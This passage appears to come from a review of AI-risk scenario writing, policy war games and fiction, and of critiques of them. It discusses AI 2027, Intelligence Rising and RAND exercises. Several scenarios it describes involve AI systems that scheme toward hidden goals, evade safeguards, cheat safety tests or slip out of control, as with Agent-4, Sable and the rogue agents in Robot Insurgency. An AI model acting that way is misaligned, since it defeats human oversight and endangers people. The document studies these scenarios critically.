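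Storytelling also influenced the plan. In the scenario, humanity is ready to trust its AI systems in 2040, and superintelligence arrives soon after. Alexander says the timing is mainly there to make the narrative flow better. He thinks that if those systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long. The team also moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find them too strange. Both decisions are reasonable, but someone using the document as a policy plan would want to know that the date in its title was chosen partly to suit the story.

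### Scenario scrutiny

The authors wrote their recommendation as a story because they think stories are a good way to find flaws in a plan. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, propose testing a policy by trying to write a plausible world in which it makes things better, and repeatedly asking what happens next. They also ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story is ignoring an obvious way to get what they want. If a treaty works only because no country ever looks for a way around it, the scenario's writer has found a problem with the treaty.

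They try the test on a law that makes AI developers strictly liable, so that a company must pay for harm its systems cause even if it was careful. In the story, Congress passes the law in 2026, and 2027 then unfolds as *AI 2027* imagines it. OpenBrain, the leading American company, is using a system called Agent-4 internally to do its research fifty times faster, but isn't sure that Agent-4 is aligned. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of the system, but if it shuts Agent-4 down, DeepCent overtakes it.

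The author now has to write the next scene, in which the liability law plays little part. The law may have prevented some risky product launches in earlier years. But Agent-4 hasn't yet harmed anyone, so nobody can sue, and if it does take control there may be no court left to hear the case. The law fails at this point in the story because it applies after harm is done, and this kind of harm can't be compensated.

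A supporter of the law might try to fix it by also requiring OpenBrain to buy insurance before using a system like Agent-4 internally. An insurer would then want evidence in 2027 that Agent-4 was safe, and without it would charge a very high premium or refuse cover. The law would then affect OpenBrain's decisions before any harm occurred. But DeepCent doesn't need the insurance, so the author has to write what China does next, and the supporter has to decide whether the policy also needs a treaty. The supporter now has a more specific proposal than "make AI companies liable" and a more specific idea of its main weakness.

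The supporter could also reject the imagined world used for the test. If the main danger is people using AI to commit crimes, then the courts survive, companies pay damages, and liability could do a lot of good. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this reply, and also that a law may be worth having as part of a larger package. They suggest that anyone defending such a law should ask how much they had to distort their usual picture of the future before the law made a difference.

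This shows a limitation of the method. The liability law failed in a world written by people who expect a race and a misaligned AI, and a policy designed for a different danger will usually look useless there. A fair test would need several worlds, preferably including some written by the policy's supporters. Passing would still prove little, because for almost any policy a skilful writer can probably find a world in which it helps. Turner and Kokotajlo treat a plausible success story as a minimum requirement and don't claim that it shows a policy is good overall.

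The equilibrium question has a weakness too. One commenter objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, and that a personal insult on television could change American policy even if the country's interests stayed the same. An author who allows only sensible moves will leave such things out, but allowing whims makes it possible to rescue any plot.

Readers have applied the method to its inventors' own work. Under the post in which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040*, one reader asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 election, and presidential candidates keep trying out more dramatic ideas. Many voters dislike the companies, and the reader thought the government already had the legal power to take them over. This is a good objection by the method's own standard, because it identifies someone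 whose strong incentive is missing from the plot.

Kokotajlo found another weakness himself. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, he said he might regret that nothing very important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home should come first, since it might be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. A list of recommendations could have included both measures without anyone asking which should come first.

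### What the writers learn

Scenario writers can also test their thinking on each other. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (Lifland and Griffin, 2024) describes an event where each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Participants then reviewed, discussed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. They considered, for example, when they would expect superintelligence if they had watched a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage.

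That question helps people find where they disagree. Suppose Ana expects superintelligence in 2045 and Ben expects it in 2030. Ana says she would still expect it in 2045 if she saw the first two stages of Ben's scenario happen, but would change her estimate to 2032 if she saw the third, in which AI systems begin doing most AI research. They disagree almost entirely about whether and when the third stage will happen, so they can stop arguing about the other four. The organisers published their instructions with notes on what they would do differently, so other groups can repeat the exercise.

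Writers can point to specific things they learned. While drafting their plan for the United States, the AI Futures Project team wanted America and China to agree to a pause before any company had an AI that could program better than humans. They realised that neither country could check that the other was keeping to a robust agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed their own policy priorities as a result.

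Alexander gives another example, about the common hope that AI models anyone can download will limit the power of the leading companies. In *AI 2027*, these open models are a year or two behind the best private ones, and the leap from roughly human ability to superintelligence also takes only a year or two. When the private models pass the human level, the open ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025 and are too weak to restrain the companies. Putting dates on the two trends revealed this problem. The conclusion depends on how fast the leap is, however. If it took twenty years, open models would have time to catch up at each stage, and the hope might be reasonable.

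These accounts are better evidence than a general claim that writing helped, because each describes a particular change and the reason for it. But they come from people who believe in the method and had spent months on it, and a change of mind isn't always an improvement. Turner and Kokotajlo warn that writers can become more confident while still confused about parts they skipped, and that imagining a future in detail may make it seem more likely.

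*What 2026 looks like* is the best evidence that doesn't rely on a writer's own impression, since anyone can compare it with what happened. But it is only one scenario, and people pay attention to it partly because it did well. Kokotajlo may be a good forecaster who would have done as well with a list of predictions. He invited critics who thought they could do better to produce an equally detailed scenario they had written in 2021. Such scenarios would help, but comparing them with his wouldn't isolate the effect of writing a story, because the forecasters would differ too.

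*Improving scenario methodology* (2017), a call for academic papers, asked for studies comparing scenario methods with alternatives such as forecasting. For AI, the evidence that writing scenarios improves the writer's thinking still consists mainly of writers' own reports. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to write a scenario or to spend the same number of hours studying the same material another way, then score both groups on questions about the following year.

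## Role-play and fiction in teaching, and what participants learn

Writing a scenario forces its author to decide what happens next, but few people will ever write one. In a role-play, each participant makes some of these decisions for one person or organisation, usually without knowing what the other players are about to do.

Educators who use role-play argue that people understand a pressure better once they have had to act under it. A student who reads that AI companies in a race may neglect safety will probably agree that they shouldn't, and may suppose that he would do better. If he plays the head of the company in second place, and a rival team has just announced a breakthrough, he may find himself arguing that the safety work can wait a turn. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences describes interviews with players of an AI "megagame", a role-play for many teams at once. One player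 remarked how easy it is to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve.

Some evidence suggests that acting out a role helps people predict decisions better than thinking about the role does. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting what the parties to real conflicts would decide. Experts and novices both did very badly when the researchers asked them to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Groups whose members took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the real decisions. In a role-play, participants can respond to other people's reactions instead of having to imagine how several people would react to one another. But this research tested how well a group's decisions predict an outcome, so it doesn't show what any member of the group understood a month later.

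The argument for using fiction to teach ethics is almost the opposite, that a story puts less pressure on students. If a lecturer asks computing students whether a company many of them hope to work for should collect less data, some will start by defending the company. With an invented company, they have nothing to defend, so they can examine the problem before they choose a side.

### One session of Intelligence Rising

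Intelligence Rising is probably the best-documented game about AI risk. It grew out of an unstructured exercise that Avin, who works at the Cambridge research centre CSER, and two Oxford researchers first tried in 2017. A five-day workshop in 2019 turned it into a game with rules. The rules made sessions more consistent and let people with less expertise run them, according to CSER's page *Intelligence Rising*.

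A session usually has eight to twelve players and lasts four or five hours. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the 2020 version, each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory, so teammates could want different things.

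Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without seeing what the others have chosen. A team gets only two policy actions a turn, which can be almost anything its members think of, such as taxing a company, lobbying a government, spying on a rival or hiring away its researchers. A government that uses both on an election has none left for AI. In the earlier, unstructured games, Avin and colleagues had a rule that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

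Teams also divide their AI researchers among projects on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. In the 2020 version, a team rolled a die once for each unit of "talent" it put into a project, so extra researchers improved the odds without guaranteeing success. A later version simplified the tree to two lanes, one for progress in language and in modelling the world, and the other for progress in AI systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New products bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce if they have actions to spare. Players often don't reduce them, and a score for global stability that starts at 7 out of 10 can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

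No set of rules could cover every action players invent, so the facilitator decides what happens. If the American team tries to nationalise Alphabet, the facilitator judges whether it succeeds and tells the players how the world has changed. The facilitator also judges how safe an advanced AI system is.

The game nears its end when a team reaches the top of the tree and can deploy either a single AI system that pursues its own goals or a large collection of AI services that together can do as much. In almost all the games the designers later reviewed, the facilitator asked the team whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns. No team ever did, although many players already knew about those concerns and some had spent the afternoon discussing them.

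In the debrief, the facilitator reveals everything that was secret. A team may discover that a rival stole its model several turns earlier and that most of the team's moves since then were pointless. The players assess how well they achieved their roles' goals, say what surprised them, and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Without this conversation, a player could easily mistake a bad die roll or the facilitator's opinion for evidence of how politics works. If time runs short, it is better to cut a turn than the debrief.

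### Forty-three games, three facilitators

The main study of the game is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which first appeared in 2024 and then in the journal *Futures* in 2025. It draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

Its data are the observations of three facilitators, who had all helped design the game and also co-wrote the study. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, asked each of them to list what they had noticed, then led a session in which they sorted the lists into themes. The facilitators had filled in a record form after only 17 of the games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to a client, but much of the remaining data must have come from memory, in some cases of sessions several years earlier.

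The facilitators thought the game could change players' beliefs a great deal. They report that playing made it normal to discuss AI transforming the world, which can seem too speculative to raise at work. Players also became humbler about their plans after seeing other teams wreck them. The worries players discussed tended to shift during a session, from privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns to catastrophe by the end.

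That last observation may not be evidence of learning, because the game moves from ordinary AI to extremely powerful AI over the same few turns. A player who worries about catastrophe in the fourth turn may only be responding to events in the game. To find out whether the player's view of the real world had changed, someone would have to ask about it before and after the game.

The players also weren't typical members of the public. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in 25 games they were most of the players. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement already worry about AI. The game may work quite differently on people who have barely thought about the subject, and the study provides little evidence about them.

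The paper acknowledges most of this. It describes its account of players' beliefs as facilitators' impressions, and it announces a separate study that would use surveys and interviews to measure the effect on players more rigorously. That study doesn't seem to have appeared yet. For now, the evidence from players themselves is mostly the feedback that Avin and colleagues reported in 2020, when most players said they would play again and many wanted to read more about the subject. Wanting to read more is a good sign, but players can enjoy a game, want to play again, and still misunderstand why it ended badly.

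### Exercises for officials

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts much closer to the crisis. A listing for a session in Montreal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, sets the opening in January 2028, whereas the exercises behind *AI 2027* started in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play out what follows, month by month. The roles include the American government, China, the press and public, the leading company's managers, and its safety team.

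Giving the safety team its own player is a good idea, because people then have to act out an argument inside one company. In the 2020 version of Intelligence Rising, the head of the laboratory would have had to argue both sides. The shorter turns also let players feel how little time a government might have, which a two-year turn hides. But according to the listing, progress accelerates from the opening scene, so a fast takeoff is built into the exercise. Players may learn what they would do in one, but not how likely it is. As with Intelligence Rising, there seems to be no published measure of what participants learned.

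RAND, where Kahn developed scenario planning, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one of these exercises, Robot Insurgency. The exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation, and has only two turns. Ten to sixteen people play the president's senior national security officials, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

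In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The officials have to advise the president before anyone knows who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories, and the officials have to advise the president again.

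Participants discovered that the best response to one culprit could be disastrous if someone else was to blame. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to mobilise quickly to stop it from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread, and it would be hard to ask for that help while moving warships towards the Chinese coast. Some looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences around critical infrastructure. An official might well remember this exercise longer than a memo on why it matters to identify attackers.

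Smith and colleagues did not test whether participants learned anything. The four runs of the exercise had 50 participants: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Notetakers recorded the questions that participants struggled with, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans they thought it should prepare. At the end, the facilitator asked participants to evaluate their first response. This was the exercise's best opportunity to observe learning, but the report doesn't include how many participants would have acted differently or why.

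*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes Viral Uplift, a scenario that RAND ran ten times with 119 participants. Someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, a pandemic follows, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation is sensible, and probably common among people who have just spent two hours in a pandemic scenario. With more participants, the study is a better record of what such people recommend, but it still does not measure what they learned.

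A third exercise, Two Moonshots, suggests that participants may rely heavily on the opinions they arrive with. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have built it and asks the government for support. Participants who thought falling behind China was the greater danger wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised the threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. To tell whether the exercise changed anyone's mind, RAND would need to know what each participant thought beforehand.

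None of this is a fault if the aim is to find gaps in the government's preparations. RAND's researchers set out to learn from the participants, and lists of recommendations suit that purpose. But RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* also claims that the games help participants refine their decision-making in a crisis. Notes on what people recommended during a game can't support that claim about teaching. RAND would need to show, for example, that officials who had played Robot Insurgency handled a different crisis better than similar officials who hadn't.

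### Fiction and role-play in computing courses

University teachers have more time with their students than a facilitator has with officials, and they can set an exam. *How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction* (Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, 2018) describes a course that combines ethical theories with short stories. In one of them, Martin Shoemaker's "Today I Am Paul", an android looks after a woman with dementia by impersonating members of her family. Students can discuss whether the android is deceiving her, and whether that is wrong if it comforts her, without having a personal stake in the answer. The case for the method is persuasive, but it rests on teaching experience rather than a comparison with students who studied the same theories through ordinary cases.

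Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, has students write the fiction themselves. In her Black Mirror Writers Room, named after a television series about technology going wrong, students imagine an existing technology slightly further developed and pitch an episode about the harm it does. Klassen and Fiesler (2022) evaluated the exercise in *"Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination"*, mainly through participants' comments. These comments can show that participants enjoyed the exercise and felt it made them think, but not whether they would spot more problems in the next product they design.

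*Using Role-Play to Scale the Integration of Ethics Across the Computer Science Curriculum* (Shapiro et al., SIGCSE 2021) proposes using role-play in many courses instead of teaching ethics in a single class. Students play the different people affected by a computing decision and argue about it. This could help with the common problem of students treating ethics as separate from programming. But the paper mostly provides evidence that the activities can fit into computing courses and that students engage with them. Showing that students reason better would require a later test on a problem they had not discussed.

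The healthcare study, whose leading questionnaire illustrates demand effects, also gave participants a harder task than rating the stories: thinking of harms that a healthcare AI might cause. More than half of the harms named by people who hadn't read a story concerned privacy or wellbeing. People who had read one spread their answers more evenly over thirteen types of harm. These answers are better evidence than ratings. However, some of the harms may have come straight from the stories, and a wider range of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. A hospital would also want to know which harms were likely, which a list of possible harms doesn't show.

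### Learning the designer's assumptions

The main objection to teaching with games is that players learn what the designer already believed. A simulated race that ends in disaster shows what happens under one set of rules with one facilitator, and it may show nothing about real companies.

The results of a role-play exercise can partly reflect its design. Intelligence Rising's designers say they built it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Their finding that companies outpaced governments in most games is partly a result of that choice. RAND's Robot Insurgency has a milder version of this problem. It withholds the attacker's identity at the start, and its first key finding is that participants wanted to know who the attacker was.

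Other people can easily mistake the results of these games for evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless use of unsafe technology. The games can show that a race is easy to imagine and hard for players to escape, but they can't validate a prediction that the designers put into the rules.

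The facilitators may also have drawn a conclusion about China that the game couldn't support. Players representing China's government tended to prioritize safety and often behaved more predictably than the American team. The facilitators say they have gradually become more accepting of the idea of China "winning" the AI race, especially if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. They have other reasons for this, mainly that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe. But most of their players came from Europe and the United States, so for four years they had mainly watched Westerners' idea of how China would behave. The facilitators themselves doubt that players who portray a country confidently also portray it accurately.

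Avin and colleagues reply that they chose a fast pace of technological progress partly because nobody can realistically play a politician in 2050 or 2100, and partly because decision-makers most need to prepare for a fast transition. They don't claim that a fast transition is certain, and they say they stress the game's bias towards fast progress in every debrief. Players can also challenge the facilitator's decisions during the debrief, and during the game they can propose actions that the designers never thought of.

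The designers can also point out that the game's assumption about the speed of AI progress has held up well. They deliberately made progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had expected. Looking back in 2024, the designers found to their chagrin that the exaggerated pace had been surprisingly accurate. But the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet, and they admit that it left little room for the smaller companies that went on to lead much of the field. Nor does a correct assumption about speed make the game's account of how governments and companies behave any more reliable.

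Disclosure is a reasonable remedy if players take it in. But they hear about the bias only at the end, after spending hours in the world it produced, and the introduction may have suggested the opposite. The briefing slides in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* describe the game to players as having "dynamics and decision junctures representative of the future of AI tech development". Green and Brock's readers believed a story about equally whether it was labelled fact or fiction. That is discouraging for disclosure, although a good debrief gives players much more than a label.

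A lecture on AI races makes as many assumptions as a game does. But players help bring about the ending of their game, so they may feel that they discovered its lesson themselves and be less inclined to question it. That feeling is much of the reason for using games.

Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, writes that RAND's exercises "inject structured feedback" into a subject that is still largely speculative. Participants do get feedback from each other. An official who proposes shutting down every robot in America will quickly hear from a colleague why that can't work. But the people who wrote the scenario choose how the world responds to a decision. A flight simulator can teach a pilot to land because engineers know how the aircraft responds to the controls, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about an AI crisis.

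An experiment could show how much the objection matters. Researchers could randomly assign groups to two versions of a game that differ in one rule. In the first version, safety work slows a company down. In the second, customers also abandon companies whose products cause accidents, so safety work also helps a company compete. After the usual debrief, the researchers would ask players how likely real companies are to neglect safety, and ask again a few weeks later. If the answers depended on which version people had played, they would have mistaken a rule of the game for a fact about the world, despite the debrief. If the two groups gave similar answers and could explain how the rule had shaped their game, they would have learned something useful about incentives.

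RAND is planning something a little like this. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly, and the researchers want to see how much such capabilities help. *Strategic Insights* also encourages other teams to design their own games about the future of AI. A game designed by people who expect slow progress and think companies have good reasons to be careful would be particularly useful, because if its players still raced each other, it would be much harder to attribute the racing to the game's rules.

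## The case against explaining AI risk through stories

When players mistake a game designer's rule for a fact about the world, they make an error that critics of AI stories have warned about for two decades. Some of these critics think people exaggerate the danger of AI. Others fear AI as much as the storytellers do, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped write the story of Sable.

### Fiction is not evidence

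When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI in the 2000s, more than half the time the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that this is a bad place to start. Writers choose events because they make a good story, so the events are not evidence of what AI will do. But people remember them and reason from them as they would from real cases, and so reach conclusions about AI that no observation supports.

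Writers almost certainly do choose events this way. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win, but it would be no fun to watch. Yudkowsky adds that correcting for such biases isn't enough, because a writer can't express uncertainty in a story. His example is a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a shimmering black discus with 45%. A novelist has to choose one of these, even when a forecaster would say "I don't know".

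The claim that people reason from films is more surprising, since nobody thinks the films are real. Yudkowsky says that people who had seen *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, but they would ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if citing a war on another planet. He once caught himself doing the same. Someone had argued from a Vernor Vinge novel that brain implants wouldn't make people much more intelligent, because the character with the best technology didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed.

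A story can also narrow the discussion to a few possible futures before anyone has looked at the evidence. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there are $2^{100}$ equally likely futures, it takes 98 bits to reduce them to four and two more to pick one. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is debating a few possibilities without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single them out.

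Eighteen years after this essay, Yudkowsky and Soares put the story of Sable in the middle of their book. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They chose a story because stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning can't.

Because of that label, they can't fairly be accused of passing off a story as a forecast. But the label doesn't answer the objection in the 2007 essay, because everyone in Yudkowsky's examples already knew they were talking about fiction. A fiction label also made little difference to Green and Brock's readers. Someone who first learns about AI risk from Sable may go on to argue about whether an AI could secretly design a virus, and never consider a catastrophe without one. Yudkowsky and Soares seem aware of this, since they also warn readers not to get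 too fixated on one narrative.

A better defence is that a story can show that something is possible. If a listener insists that a program with no body could never hurt anyone, a story in which every step is feasible refutes that claim, though it doesn't show how likely the harm is. The 2007 essay also allows a writer's choices some weight when they reflect the writer's honest forecast. On that basis, the ending of Sable's story, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess, deserves more weight than the story's pace, which they deliberately made slow.

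This defence works only if the argument holds up without the story, and some readers doubt that it does. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story, so a critic is left to answer a metaphor. The Spectator's review of the book, *The end is nigh*, calls the argument urgent but not well developed. A reader can check by removing the parable from a chapter and seeing what claim is left. The claim that a safeguard may fail on a model that reasons in a new way does remain, but the failure of Galvanic's safeguard in the story is not evidence for it.

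### The wrong villain

A plot usually needs someone who wants something and an opponent. In a story about AI, the easiest opponent to write is a machine with a body, a face and a grudge. A real system could be dangerous without any of these, so people who learn about AI from such plots will watch for the wrong warning signs.

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a review by Britain's Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is the best-known statement of the worry about how popular culture depicts AI. It starts from the idea that people form a shared understanding of a new technology partly through the stories different groups tell about it. The Royal Society's announcement of the review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts Western stories, which mostly show hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator,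 with Japanese ones, where the machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. This difference presumably means that the killer robot owes more to culture than to the technology itself. The announcement also criticises films such as *Ex Machina* for sexualising AI and so reinforcing stereotypes.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study AI narratives, have paid particular attention to embodied, human-like machines. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal treat public perception of AI as an important ethical issue and examine what people in Britain believe AI is and which utopian and dystopian stories they accept. People's beliefs about what AI is affect what they think could go wrong. A robot's body puts the danger in one place, where people can see it, lock it out or shoot it. But software that manages a hospital's drug orders has no visible form and can run as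 thousands of copies. A human face also suggests human motives such as resentment, which played no part when the agent went to the wrong place for its coin.

Yudkowsky has a similar complaint about the Borg, the villainous cyborgs of *Star Trek*. He says viewers who see a few of them come to expect that anyone with a brain implant will be cold and walk with heavy steps, a stereotype based on "literally zero evidence". He also thinks a film about a robot army turns the subject into a contest between "us" and "them", so people ask who will win and forget that engineers could build many different kinds of mind.

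The Royal Society and people who warn about extinction can agree that a red-eyed robot explains very little, but their aims differ somewhat. The Royal Society wants more varied portrayals to secure public confidence in AI's potential. Someone who thinks the technology may kill everyone is unlikely to want the public to be more confident, and may suspect that a friendlier picture would be just as misleading as the Terminator.

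The objection is much weaker against the more careful stories. Gwern's HQU has no body and doesn't hate anyone, and Ruth Keane's story has no villain, only a model that passed a test it should have failed. Even titotal, a pseudonymous critic of AI scenarios, has written one. In *Slopworld 2035*, an architecture firm announces that it will fire 99% of its architects and replace them with chatbots, and the danger comes from mediocre AI. After the story, titotal lists the real trends behind it and explains why he thinks the scenario is very unlikely. More writers could do the same.

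Removing motives altogether would also be a mistake. The scheming system Carlsmith describes has a goal and a plan for reaching it, and a story that left these out would hide the danger. But the writer has to show where the goal came from and keep it from looking like malice. That is difficult over a long plot, because words like "want" and "decide" suggest human feelings.

### Detail and borrowed authority

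In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus objects that *AI 2027* is a work of fiction "crafted to look like science", though he enjoyed it and approves of its aim of getting people to act. Readers take graphs, citations and dated events as signs of research, but a writer can supply all of them without knowing how one step leads to the next or how likely each step is. Readers will therefore trust a detailed scenario more than the evidence justifies.

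Marcus's most useful examples concern missing steps. The scenario's AI systems grow more impressive from Agent-1 to Agent-5, and he complains that it leaves out how anyone built them. Agent-2 improves with the help of training data that its own copies generate. Marcus accepts that this works in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but objects that nobody knows how to generate reliable data about a drone war between India and Pakistan. By Agent-3, the reader is learning about the system through a briefing to the president, which keeps the plot moving as it would in a thriller but lets the writer of a forecast skip the engineering.

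Marcus also multiplies probabilities. He supposes that the story needs eight independent things to happen and generously, in his view, gives each a 5% chance:

$$0.05^8 \approx 0.00000000004$$

That is about one in 26 billion, and Marcus concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. But the result depends almost entirely on the 5%. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of about one in six. The steps aren't independent either, since an AI that is excellent at research makes the next AI more likely. And the warning could be right even if the exact story doesn't come true, because other routes could lead to the same ending. His criticism that the scenario should have included probabilities for its main steps is stronger, especially since people are prone to the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed combination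 of events more likely than one of the events alone.

The scenario's early chapters have proved more accurate than Marcus expected. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and called the scenario a house of "improbable longshots". *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. It adds that, at this pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, although the project expects slower growth in computing power to delay this. The project was grading its own work, and the grades cover only the least dramatic year, but 65% is still a surprisingly good result for predictions described as longshots.

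The computational physicist titotal (2025) gives the most detailed criticism of the research behind *AI 2027* in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He suggests that the mixture of a compelling story and seemingly rigorous research may have made *AI 2027* go viral. He read the roughly 300 lines of code behind its forecast of when AI will be able to do a researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a human.

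One of the forecast's two methods uses "time horizons" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it usually succeeds at tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If $T_0$ is the length of the first doubling and $\alpha$ is the reduction, then infinitely many doublings take

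$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + T_0(1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{\alpha} = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A model that could manage only a billionth of a second of work in 2025 would still overtake every programmer by 2029. titotal acknowledges that the curve might still be a fair approximation over a short period. But such a strange curve needs good evidence, and he found the forecasters' reasons for choosing it weak. In the original version, they also treated the 10% as certain, although the results depend heavily on it.

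The forecasters' other method shows more directly how detail can mislead. Their write-up fits a curve to AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when the scores will level off. The simulation instead uses the forecasters' own estimates, which one of them told titotal were "informed" by the curve. A reader who saw the graph could easily think the forecast date was calculated from the data.

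To show how little can be concluded from the data, titotal drew six curves that arguably all fit them. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in less than a year, in about ten years, or never. He doesn't mind rough models or science fiction, but he objects when people combine them, present the result as rigorous research and base life decisions on it.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland accepted several of these corrections and paid titotal $500 for them, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the work but argues that in several places he demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal about the curve, whose probability its author had already set to roughly zero when trying out the code.

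That experiment illustrates the best argument for detail. Because the forecasters published their code, a stranger could find the flaw, change the assumption and see what happened, which nobody can do with a novel or a vague warning. But very few of the scenario's many readers will have looked at the code. The detail made the work easier for experts to correct, but it also made it more impressive to readers who hadn't checked it. Forecasters could keep most of the benefit by stating next to each graph whether its numbers come from data or from their own judgement.

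### Who benefits from the story

A story in which AI is about to overpower humanity also implies that AI companies are building the most powerful product in history. Companies that seem close to one can raise more money from investors and get more help from governments. Marcus concludes that people who tell such stories to slow the companies down are speeding them up, and calls the scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thinks that stories about rivalry between America and China will add to the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who will then give more money and power to whichever companies are racing fastest.

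Marcus agrees that the storytellers have good intentions, so defending their motives doesn't answer him. A stronger reply is that the same story gives governments a reason to restrict the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want superhuman AI development to stop, which a company promoting its AI would be unlikely to say. A warning can also be true even if somebody makes money from it. Marcus offers no evidence that any investor or official acted because of a scenario. His point about hawks is more convincing, since Alexander, who worked on the scenario, had a similar fear.

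Researchers who study the harm AI does now, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, make a separate argument, that stories about extinction draw attention away from this harm. Legislators, journalists and donors have limited time, and if they spend it on extinction, they can't spend it on a worker who loses his job because of a faulty algorithm or a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image. Extinction makes a much more exciting story, so it will tend to get more of their time, and these people will get less help.

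This distraction argument depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, which researchers can test. A story about extinction could instead get someone interested in AI who then learns about faulty algorithms. Some remedies also address both dangers. A law that lets outsiders inspect AI systems, for example, could help expose both a discriminatory hiring tool and a model that cheats on safety tests. But a government still has to decide which inspectors to hire first, and a story that makes one danger vivid and leaves out the others doesn't help it choose.

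### Stories that machines read

A newer worry is that stories about AI risk may affect AI models as well as people. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, including novels about evil AI and papers about how AI might deceive people. A model that has learned from this text how AI systems behave may behave the same way when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It resembles the moment in Gwern's story when HQU recognises itself in old writing about Clippy.

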